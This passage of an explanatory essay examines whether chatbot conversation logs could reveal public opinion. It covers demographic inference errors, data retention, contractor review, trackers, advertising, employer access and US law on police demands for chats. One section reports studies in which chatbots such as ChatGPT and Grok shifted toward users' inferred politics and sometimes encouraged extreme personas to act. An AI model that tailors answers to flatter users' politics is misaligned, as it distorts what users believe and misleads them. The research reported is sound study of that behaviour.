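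Weighting also requires the analyst to know who the users are. Some providers may have ages and locations on file. Where they do not, a language model can guess, but Zaman and Garimella found that its mistakes follow stereotypes. Among 1,057 donors in four countries, the model misidentified half of the women as men, often because they asked about programming or finance. It placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It put none of the 59 donors aged 45 or over in the right age group. An analyst who relied on these guesses would give extra weight to the wrong people and might not identify the older users.

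Chat logs could still show whether disapproval was rising or falling if critics were always three times as talkative, but talkativeness changes with events. If recorded disapproval increased after a rise in fuel prices, the government might have more critics, or the existing ones might have more to say. Zu found a jump in stated opinions among American users after the 2024 election result. The jump was just as large, at 8.5 percentage points, in political conversations that were not about the election, so leaving out election talk would not have removed it.

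### The chatbot's part in the record

Survey interviewers read everyone the same question in a neutral voice because people adjust their answers to whoever is asking, but a chatbot adjusts to its user. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had programs with different political personas talk to ChatGPT and to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the programs never stated their ideology, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources depending on the persona. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for extreme personas, whom the chatbots sometimes encouraged to act on their views.

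Chatbots can shift their answers toward the politics a user states. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), telling six leading models that the user was a conservative Republican moved their alignment on an American opinion survey 28 to 62 percentage points to the right.

If a chatbot's agreement hardens a user's opinion during the conversation, the log overstates how strongly the user held it at the start. How often this happens is unclear, since the users in the audit were programs with no opinions to change. Analysts also cannot assume that such effects cancel out across a population. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research by Törnberg and Schimmel that found chatbots accommodated conservatives more than liberals when users stated their identity. A chatbot built to defend the government might instead talk some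 users out of a complaint or teach them to keep it to themselves.

The analyst can reduce the problem by reading only the user's first message, but she would lose a lot of material because politics comes up most often in long conversations. Earlier conversations can also affect a new one. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people through its memory and custom instructions, which carry over between chats. Its later answers matched the political views that the remarks implied. A regular user may therefore have had months of agreement from the chatbot before typing the first message of a new chat.

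### Search data and list experiments

Researchers had already used one kind of private record to study opinions that people hide. In *The Cost of Racial Animus on a Black Candidate* (2014), the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz measured how often Google searches in different parts of the United States contained a racial slur. He then compared Barack Obama's vote in each area with that of John Kerry, the white Democratic candidate in 2004. Obama did worse than expected where such searches were common, and Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that prejudice reduced his share of the national vote by about four percentage points. Earlier studies based on surveys had found little effect.

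The method worked without anyone knowing why a particular person had typed the slur. It only required such searches to be more common in places with more prejudice, and it ranked places rather than counting prejudiced people. Researchers could also check its results against real votes. A ruler who rigs elections has no real votes to check against, so he could not easily tell a good estimate from a bad one.

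Google Flu Trends shows how estimates based on user logs can go wrong. The service, which estimated the spread of influenza from searches, predicted about twice as many doctor's visits for flu-like illness in the winter of 2012–13 as the American health authorities recorded. The error came to light only because doctors were counting patients. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) attributes part of the error to Google's own changes to its search engine, which altered what people typed, and chatbot companies change their products far more often.

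It isn't clear that chat logs reveal beliefs better than search histories do. Zaman and Garimella also collected their Indian donors' Google and YouTube histories and used the same model to infer the same facts from each source. For voting preference, the model scored 0.52 with chat logs and 0.46 with Google searches. It also inferred education better from chat logs, but it inferred income better from Google searches and religion better from YouTube searches. With 212 people, a gap as small as the one for voting could easily be due to chance.

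An analyst who wanted to check her estimate could run a list experiment, a survey method that estimates how many people hold an opinion without revealing which ones do. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus "I disapprove of the government". If the first group agrees with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.5, about 30% of people disapprove. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015 and put support for Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found a much larger gap in China, where more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly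 but only 50–70% did in list experiments.

List experiments are imprecise. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Respondents may also undercount when the list is longer, which makes support look lower than it is, and a frightened person may not believe the method protects him. (Randomised response, a related technique, uses something like a coin toss to hide each answer.) But a list experiment can use a random sample of the population, which chat logs cannot provide. If the experiment put disapproval at 30% while the logs showed 56%, the analyst could work out that critics were about three times as talkative as other users and adjust the next month's figures to match. She would have to repeat the survey whenever an election, a scandal or a rise in fuel prices gave people a new reason to talk.

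## What chatbot companies keep, read and use

An analyst can make these estimates only if somebody has kept the conversations. Providers keep most of them by default, often in more than one copy, and some copies last much longer than others.

### One conversation and its copies

Suppose a teacher in Lyon asks ChatGPT whether she could lose her job for joining a strike. Her prompt goes to a model on the provider's servers, along with the provider's instructions and the earlier conversation, as Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues explain in *Tracking Conversations* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, the company records what she typed, the date and time, her device and her IP address, which shows roughly where she is. It also has the name, contact details and date of birth from her account. An analyst at OpenAI could weight the data by rough location, and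 by age for users who gave their real birthdays, but would probably have to guess users' sex and income.

The chat stays in the teacher's account until she deletes it, even if she archives it, according to OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026. ChatGPT may also save details to its memory, which it uses to tailor later answers. Some memories are details a user asked a chatbot to remember, and others are inferences from past chats. A note that she teaches in Lyon and is thinking of striking would fit on one line. Anyone looking for strikers could search such notes faster than three years of lesson plans.

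If she deletes the chat, it vanishes from her screen at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. But if she uploaded a union leaflet, ChatGPT may have saved it in a separate file library, where it stays until she deletes it too. In company accounts, backups of deleted library files can last up to another 30 days. OpenAI may also keep material for longer if it banned the material for breaking its rules, or if the law requires it. In 2025 a court made the company preserve even chats that users had deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025).

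A training copy of a chat can also outlive the original. OpenAI trains its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*, 13 March 2026). It may therefore hold a de-identified copy of the teacher's chat, with her name and other identifying details removed but the rest of the text kept. Once OpenAI has separated this copy from her account, deleting the original does not remove it. The police could not easily find her from the copy unless she had mentioned her school, but an analyst could still include it in a count of people who worry about striking.

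Anthropic keeps similar copies of conversations with Claude but sets time limits on more of them. The table compares ordinary consumer accounts. The ChatGPT column reflects OpenAI's rules as of August and November 2026, and the Claude column reflects Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026.

| Type of record | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit, but the user can delete it |
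| Chat the user has deleted | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| De-identified copy for training | No limit given | Up to 5 years |
| Chat that broke the rules | No limit given | Up to 2 years if software flagged it |
| Software's scores for a flagged chat | No limit given | Up to 7 years |

Anthropic introduced the five-year period in 2025. It told existing users to decide by 8 October whether to allow training, and anyone who missed the deadline had to decide before using Claude again. The five-year period covers only chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of models already trained. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer more private modes. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and Anthropic does not train on incognito chats.

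OpenAI stores Europeans' data in the United States and in other countries where its affiliates or suppliers operate. The teacher's question about a French strike may therefore be stored on a server in Texas, where it would be subject to US courts.

These retention rules also affect whose opinions an analyst would find. People who delete their chats or use temporary ones mostly disappear from the record within about a month, and they are probably more cautious than other users. A ministry that obtained five years of saved history would mainly have conversations from people who thought they had nothing to hide or never bothered to delete anything. Among deleted chats, companies keep those that broke their usage rules longest, so the ones still stored would contain a disproportionate amount about weapons and fraud.

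Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". But users benefit from some of this collection. A man who has discussed his illness with a chatbot for months does not want to explain his diagnosis again every morning. That is a good reason to save chats, but a weaker one for saving them indefinitely by default, since a two-year-old conversation about a lost suitcase is of little use to him.

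### Who reads the chats

Automated systems screen chats first. Anthropic's software scores them for possible breaches of the company's rules. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI's software passes chats in which it detects a possible threat of violence to human reviewers, who may alert the police if the danger seems immediate.

OpenAI lets authorised staff and outside service providers see users' conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, help with technical problems or support requests, deal with legal matters, or improve its models. Users can opt out only of the use of their conversations to improve models.

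Improving models takes a lot of human reading. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Their work included training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. The contractors do not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

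OpenAI first runs the conversations through a program called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the program can make mistakes and miss unusual identifiers. For example, it might remove the teacher's name but leave a remark that she is the only Latin teacher at a school beside a particular railway station.

In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit that would represent a larger group of users if a court allows it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled users about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. Cox's reporting supports the claim that outsiders read real chats, but the number of conversations and the lack of consent remain allegations.

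OpenAI had already said, in response to Cox's report, that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt. When Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, it did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page. OpenAI's help pages do disclose that outside providers may read chats to improve its models, but it is less clear whether that amounts to consent from users who never opened those pages. Project Liberty's *Your AI chatbot history is being collected and used* (2026) puts OpenAI's privacy policy at 3,000 words, and most people accept such documents in under five seconds. Constantin argues that a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court settles part of this question in Europe, because a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them.

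Anthropic, like OpenAI, has people review chats. It confirmed that they review chats from users who have switched the relevant setting on, after it removes account identifiers. Google also tells users of its chatbot, Gemini, that people review some saved chats.

The contractors' work shows that reading private conversations on a large scale is already routine. It does not produce an opinion poll, because they are judging the chatbot's answers and have no reason to count its users' views. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them. If so, some of the candour in the logs depends on users not knowing that contractors read them.

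### What other companies can see

Outside companies can learn about a conversation even if the provider never gives them its logs. Many chatbot websites load other companies' code to measure traffic, show advertisements or offer customer support, and that code can send information back to its owner. Jazlan and colleagues tested this on 20 popular chatbots in April 2026. They opened a new account on each and typed "pregnancy test near me". Then they checked whether anything the browser had sent contained the prompt, the web address of the chat, or the account holder's name or email address, including coded versions.

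| What the test found | Chatbots, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Shared information with at least one outside company | 17 |
| Loaded outside code for measuring use | 17 |
| Loaded outside code for advertising | 12 |
| Sent out the address or identifier of the chat | 15 |
| Sent out readable text of the prompt and the reply | 3 |

Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn were the three that sent out readable text. They used Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so that a site's designers can replay the visit. The recordings included the user's name and email address. All three companies named some outside recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity. Genspark also passed the full prompt to Google to display a map.

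The leak from Claude was smaller. Its web page sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, a customer-support company, as soon as the page loaded, without the user asking for support. Intercom also received the title of the chat, which contained a keyword from the prompt. Anthropic's privacy policy does list many of the outside companies on its site.

Three chatbots sent nothing to outside companies: Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo. This is less reassuring for Google and Meta, which have large advertising businesses of their own. Gemini sent chat titles to Google Analytics, which counts as the same company. Six other chatbots, including Character.AI, sent Meta an advertising cookie, a small file that helps it recognise a browser.

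Most outside recipients learned that a conversation had taken place but not what it said. A chat identifier contains no text, though it may lead to the text if the user has made the chat public. Perplexity and SeaArt also sent out email addresses in hashed form, as a code that is always the same for a given address. A company that receives the same code from several websites can tell that one person visited them all. An advertiser might therefore know that a regular reader of an opposition newspaper was using a chatbot late on Tuesday, but not that she was asking about strikes. That would be almost useless for estimating public opinion and only slightly useful for finding opponents.

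In the private modes that some chatbots offer, no names, email addresses or chat contents reached outside companies. But the researchers tried only one prompt on each site, and they used Chrome, which does not block trackers the way Safari and Firefox do. Such a test also cannot detect data that a provider later passes on from its own servers, because it covers only what leaves the user's browser.

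Outsiders can also harvest prompts through browser extensions, small programs that people add to their browsers. A 2025 audit that Jazlan and colleagues cite found that extensions offering AI assistance were sharing users' prompts, the contents of web pages and identifiers with tracking companies. Other researchers they cite examined ChatGPT add-ons built by outside developers. Some collected data that OpenAI's rules forbid, and only 5.8% disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies. An add-on can therefore expose a user's conversations even if the chatbot provider handles them carefully.

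This is evidence that outsiders collect prompts, not that they trade them. But a market researcher could buy chats directly from users, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did for their study.

### Learning what customers want

Chat logs are an excellent way for a firm to learn what its own users like. If thousands of people tell ChatGPT to shorten its answers, OpenAI learns that the answers are too long without running a survey. People who are using a chatbot to get something done also have no reason to be polite about its faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published counts of what people use their chatbots for, and Anthropic has built a tool called Clio for this kind of analysis. The logs are less helpful for learning about people who gave up on the product, because those people have stopped adding to them.

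OpenAI's policy also lets it combine or de-identify personal data for research, for example to improve its services, and share the results with others. A count of how many users in Lyon asked about strikes would contain no names, so OpenAI could apparently produce one for its own research without breaking its policy.

Advertising has given providers a more profitable use for the same information. Perplexity began experimenting with advertisements in 2024 and Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling". PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI has an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year.

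In Europe, OpenAI asks users of its Free and Go plans for consent to show them advertisements personalised using their past chats. Users who refuse can choose a free version that has no advertisements but tighter usage limits. If they don't, they see what OpenAI calls generic advertisements, which it selects using their location, the time of day and the current chat.

OpenAI says that it never sells users' data and does not share their conversations with advertisers or marketing partners. Advertisers do not need to see anyone's chats, because they can pay OpenAI to choose the audience. They receive totals, such as the number of people who clicked. When OpenAI promotes its own products elsewhere, it does give marketing partners some information about its users, including identifiers such as an IP address or a hashed email address and details such as whether someone has signed up for the free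 plan.

OpenAI's policies also allow it to receive purchase records from advertisers, which it can use to measure how well the advertisements work. If OpenAI infers from a man's chats that he wants running shoes, it may later find out whether he bought a pair. The analyst in the ministry has no comparable record for checking an inference that the man dislikes the ruler. Mistakes also do less harm in advertising, since someone who sees an advertisement for the wrong shoes can ignore it.

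Advertising could eventually make the logs a worse record of opinion if it fills them with opinions that someone paid to put there. In their essay on Schneier's site, Schneier and Nathan Sanders ask whether a chatbot might slant its answers on a political issue because a party had paid for it. They raise this as a future risk, not as something that has happened.

### What employers can see

Many people use chatbots through accounts their employers control. OpenAI tells users that the administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to read the conversations on it. OpenAI may also tell an employer that an employee has a personal account if she registered it with her work email address.

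OpenAI does not train on business customers' chats by default, and it saves them until the user deletes them. The owner of an Enterprise account can set a different period of at least 90 days. For firms that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic's standard practice in November 2025 was to delete prompts and replies within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and some customers had agreements under which it kept nothing.

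A manager could learn some of what his staff think from their chats with a workplace chatbot. Suppose he asks an engineer to comment on a product launch plan. She types into the company chatbot that the plan is hopeless and the date is a fantasy, and asks for a politer version. The manager receives two paragraphs about "challenging timelines", but an administrator could find the original in her chat history. Her answers to a staff survey would probably have been closer to the polite version.

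However, the engineer knows that the account belongs to the company, and she may be as careful with it as the American service members were with their official health questionnaire. She can also complain to a free chatbot on her own phone. Employees are therefore likely to be more candid on company accounts about their work than about the people in charge of it. The logs may show that nobody understands the new expenses system, for instance, because people who are stuck have to explain the problem to get help.

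A large employer could count such problems across thousands of staff without looking at names. But if a manager quoted a chat in somebody's pay review, the rest of the team would probably type their complaints only on their own phones.

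## How American police and agencies obtain chats

If an engineer complains to a chatbot on her own phone, her manager cannot read what she types, but the police might. They can search the phone or seek the chats from the provider, and sometimes the provider reports chats to the police without being asked.

American authorities need different legal documents to get different kinds of data from a provider. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires only a subpoena for account details such as a name or email address. A subpoena is a formal demand for records that prosecutors and some agencies can issue without asking a judge. OpenAI requires a search warrant, which a judge has to approve, for the chats. It based this rule on the Constitution, a 1986 statute and an informed guess about how both apply to chatbots.

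### The law on records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up such evidence. The warrant must describe what the police may search. Since 1967, the Supreme Court has held that the government conducts a search when it intrudes on privacy that a person can reasonably expect.

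For a long time the Fourth Amendment gave little protection to records that a company held. In 1976 the Supreme Court decided that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because by giving them to the bank he had taken the risk that it would pass them on. In 1979 it said the same about the phone numbers a person dials. Taken literally, this reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave chat logs unprotected, since users send their messages to a company.

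Two later decisions limited the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a customer's messages. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's mobile had connected to. The Court reasoned that such records reveal far more than a bank slip and that people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

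Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 with the email and data-processing firms of that decade in mind. Section 2703 sets out what the government must obtain before a provider gives it customer data, and it protects the contents of communications more strongly than records such as names and addresses. It allows the government to get some stored contents with a subpoena if it notifies the customer, but *Warshak* held this unconstitutional for emails, and technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for contents since then.

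### Whether a prompt counts as contents

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn argues that a chatbot prompt is an electronic communication. A prosecutor might object that a prompt, unlike an email, goes to a machine rather than a person. She answers that visiting a website also means exchanging data with a machine, and that American courts have called those exchanges electronic communications for over 20 years. Courts have disagreed more about which parts are contents, but search queries and text typed into online forms have qualified. She thinks prompts and chatbot replies plainly qualify too, because the Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

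Pfefferkorn also cites Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law who reach the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history. They argue that a communication can have contents even if no second person receives it. If they are right, and if AI companies are among the kinds of provider the Act covers, section 2703 protects chats as it protects emails.

This is a good argument, but it is largely untested. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the panellists mostly agreed with the argument but admitted that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. The Act also has no rule for excluding evidence that police obtained in breach of it, so a defendant who wanted a judge to throw out his chats would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

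The panel also saw a difficulty with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user across several services. If several companies can see the data along the way, a court might find that the user had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Yet agents are among the most revealing systems. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that agents connected to a person's email or browser may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and passwords.

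### The Maine and xAI warrants

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a federal search warrant for ChatGPT data, the first known according to *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025). Department of Homeland Security investigators had been trying to identify the administrator of several hidden websites that carried child sexual abuse material. He told an undercover agent in an online chat that he used ChatGPT, and he shared some of his prompts and the answers.

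Department of Homeland Security agents asked OpenAI to find the account behind a set of ChatGPT prompts and hand over the user's other conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and any payment data. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, according to Cyber Security News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*. Gizmodo pointed out that the prompts apparently had nothing to do with the user's alleged crimes. They were useful for finding the account because hardly anyone else could have typed the same words and received the same replies. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect.

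Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers the warrant's scope proper. The agents already had strong reasons to suspect this man but did not know his name. They asked only for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, long replies, so they were very unlikely to identify the wrong person.

The agent's sworn statement cites section 2703, and Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the federal government accepts that the Act covers chatbots. She admits that the agent may have copied the template he usually uses when seeking emails. One paragraph from a field office in Portland, Maine, is weak evidence of what the Justice Department would argue if it risked losing a case.

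The FBI used a more conventional warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. The FBI already knew who he was, so it could specify his account. The warrant is sealed, and its legal basis is unknown. xAI's policy is vaguer than OpenAI's, because xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which it requires for chats.

### Searching for everyone who typed something

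In a reverse prompt search, investigators start with a prompt and look for the users who typed it. The Maine warrant took this form, although it was aimed at one man. If OpenAI can find the account of the user who asked about Sherlock Holmes and Q, it can probably find the accounts of everyone who asked something more common.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, gives "how to protect myself at a protest" as an example of a sensitive prompt. Suppose somebody burns a police car at a protest, and the police demand the names of everyone in the city who typed that prompt in the week before. They would get a list of people who became suspects only because they typed it. Few would have any connection with the fire, but many would probably oppose whatever the crowd was protesting against. This kind of demand comes closer to a search for opinions than any other that American police make of technology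 companies.

A search of chats for exact words would miss most people who share a worry, because they would phrase it differently, and a journalist or an anxious parent might type the same sentence as a protester. Pfefferkorn describes the same problem with reverse keyword warrants, which order a search engine company to identify everyone who searched for a particular phrase. A warrant for everyone who searched for a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza delivery driver.

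Such demands could multiply quickly, as Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests. A geofence warrant requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and they eventually made up over a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. In July 2025 Google moved the location records onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer comply with these warrants.

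State courts disagree about whether Google searches are private. Best Lawyers reports that in 2023 the Colorado Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in Google search history under the state's constitution. The court said judges must examine warrants for search history with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching is a form of free expression. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, according to Fallon.

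OpenAI's policy gives users some protection, because it requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A demand for everyone who typed a popular sentence would not do that. But the company can change its policy, and a court could order it to comply with such a demand anyway.

### What *Chatrie* settles

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) is the most important ruling so far for chat logs, although it concerns phone location data. In 2019, after a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police got a geofence warrant for phones within 150 metres of it. Google first gave them anonymised location data for 19 users. The police looked more closely at nine and then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

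The government argued that obtaining Chatrie's data was not a search, because the data covered only two hours and he had chosen to turn on Google's location service. On 29 June 2026 the Court disagreed by six votes to three. It said the Fourth Amendment applies however little data the police take. It also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, because almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something. The Court said people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

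This reasoning applies well to chat logs. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) find a two-part test in the judgment, which considers how sensitive the data are and whether the user shared them because he wanted the company itself to see or use them. Chats easily pass the first part. On the second, a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot user does want the company to use his words, because it can't answer him otherwise. But Google also has to use a person's location to tell him about his commute, and the government's argument still failed.

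*Chatrie* therefore makes it very likely that police need a warrant for chats, and makes the Pennsylvania ruling on searches harder to defend. The case didn't involve chats, so it doesn't settle the question. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the decision would "send seismic waves" through the law, while Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it a modest extension of *Carpenter*.

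The Court left open whether the geofence warrant itself was valid, which matters more for reverse prompt searches. Lower courts now have to decide what probable cause means when the police search a crowd. Laperruque and Ringrose describe a strict standard that would require probable cause to think everyone in the group had committed the crime, which would rule out almost all reverse searches. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser standard during the hearing, requiring only that everyone was likely to be either a culprit or a witness. Even that would be hard to meet with prompts, because someone typing at home has usually not witnessed the crime, as a person near a bank robbery may have.

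Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that at least the later stages of the search were unlawful because the warrant, though signed by a judge, let the police decide whose data to examine next. She noted that the police first wanted more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted.

### How many requests there are

OpenAI publishes counts of the requests it receives from governments. The table combines figures from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 with the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency* page. The counts do not separate American requests from foreign ones.

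| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Chats and other content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The total rose elevenfold in eighteen months but is still tiny. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over content from 84 accounts in response to ordinary content requests. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one in ten million.

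Anthropic receives far fewer government requests. It had none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, according to its *Government Requests Report*, it had two requests for content and 20 for account details, and it provided data in response to nine of the 22.

These figures exclude chats that police find without asking a provider. In an August 2026 Washington Post investigation, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations. Police and litigants must have obtained chats in more cases than this, since they do not present everything they collect. In many of the 12 cases, the chats came from a search of someone's device, according to the Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

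Police often search phones with the owner's consent. In September 2025 officers in Springfield, Missouri, woke a student called Ryan Schaefer, whom they suspected of damaging 17 cars, and he agreed to let them search his phone. At 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in, and later whether "they" could know it was him. He pleaded guilty. A defence lawyer told the Post that most people consent to such searches, though they shouldn't.

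Users also cannot count on the privilege that protects what they tell a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use the conversations in which Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, had asked Claude about his defence against fraud charges. Agents had taken the conversations from his devices under a warrant. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) explains that a judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT queries of a civil litigant without a lawyer that same month because they were preparation for the case. Neither ruling would help someone who had only told a chatbot their opinion of the president.

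### Subpoenas and secret orders

Some American agencies have been trying to identify people because of their opinions, though not through chatbots as far as is known. The Department of Homeland Security can issue administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval. EFF has compiled a list of those it sent to technology companies from 2025 onwards to identify people who had criticised or documented Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or had attended protests. In the second half of 2025 the targets included 11 Reddit accounts that had posted content "critical of ICE actions". The department withdrew three of those subpoenas after Reddit objected, and it withdrew others when users went to court. In at least two cases it then switched to a subpoena from a grand jury, a panel that investigates crimes. The Justice Department has also pursued ICE's critics. In Bloomberg Government's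 *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics*, one user's lawyer said some of her client's posts were as simple as an expletive followed by "ICE".

None of the subpoenas on EFF's list is for chat logs, and subpoenas are poorly suited to finding hidden opinions. An agency can read a public Reddit post and use a subpoena to get the author's name, but it has not seen what people write in a private chat. If someone makes a chat public through a link, however, an agency that disliked it could try to unmask the author in the same way.

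Intelligence agencies can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain chats and account details, and national security letters to obtain limited information about who a user is. The law lets companies report such demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. These ranges leave room for a good deal of spying on individuals, but not for an order covering the chats of millions of Americans.

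### When companies go to the police

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that reports a customer on its own initiative needs no warrant. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to volunteer the contents of communications to the government, but makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Police can also request data under this exception. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten such requests it received in the second half of 2025.

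OpenAI's software flags chats for its reviewers, who report a user to the police if a chat shows an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In May 2026 the FBI passed on one such report to police in Palm Beach County, Florida. The report concerned Darren Zhou, who had spent months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

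Before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account for breaking its rules but decided not to tell the Canadian authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for that decision, and victims' families sued, alleging that the company lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since said it will be more proactive about reporting users.

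A lower threshold would probably catch more people like Zhou, but it would also produce more false reports. If reviewers wrongly reported one in 100,000 of 800 million users, the police would receive the names of 8,000 harmless people, many of them novelists or people venting. OpenAI would not tell the Post how many users it has reported.

American law requires providers to report child abuse material when they find it, and these reports far outnumber government requests for data. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists 15,079 for the same period, most of which came from matching uploaded files against known images.

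These reports contain nothing about politics. But the scanning behind them shows that a company can search huge numbers of chats without a judge's approval and pass on only the names it thinks the authorities should have. Software that detects threats against a former girlfriend could also be used to detect contempt for a minister, though in the United States the emergency exception would not cover a report of such contempt.

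### Could the government get an opinion poll this way?

Warrants for individual accounts are nearly useless for learning what Americans as a whole think, though each can show one person's views in great detail. The 84 accounts whose content OpenAI disclosed in late 2025 belonged largely to people whom investigators had some reason to look into. Even a poll of 84 randomly chosen accounts would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

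The government could not lawfully fix this by asking for data from more accounts, because judges issue search warrants for evidence of crimes and disliking the president is not a crime. A reverse prompt search would cover every user, but it also requires a crime to investigate, and it would count only the people who had typed certain words. The only known handover of chats on the scale of a national poll came in a copyright lawsuit, when a court ordered OpenAI to produce twenty million conversations.

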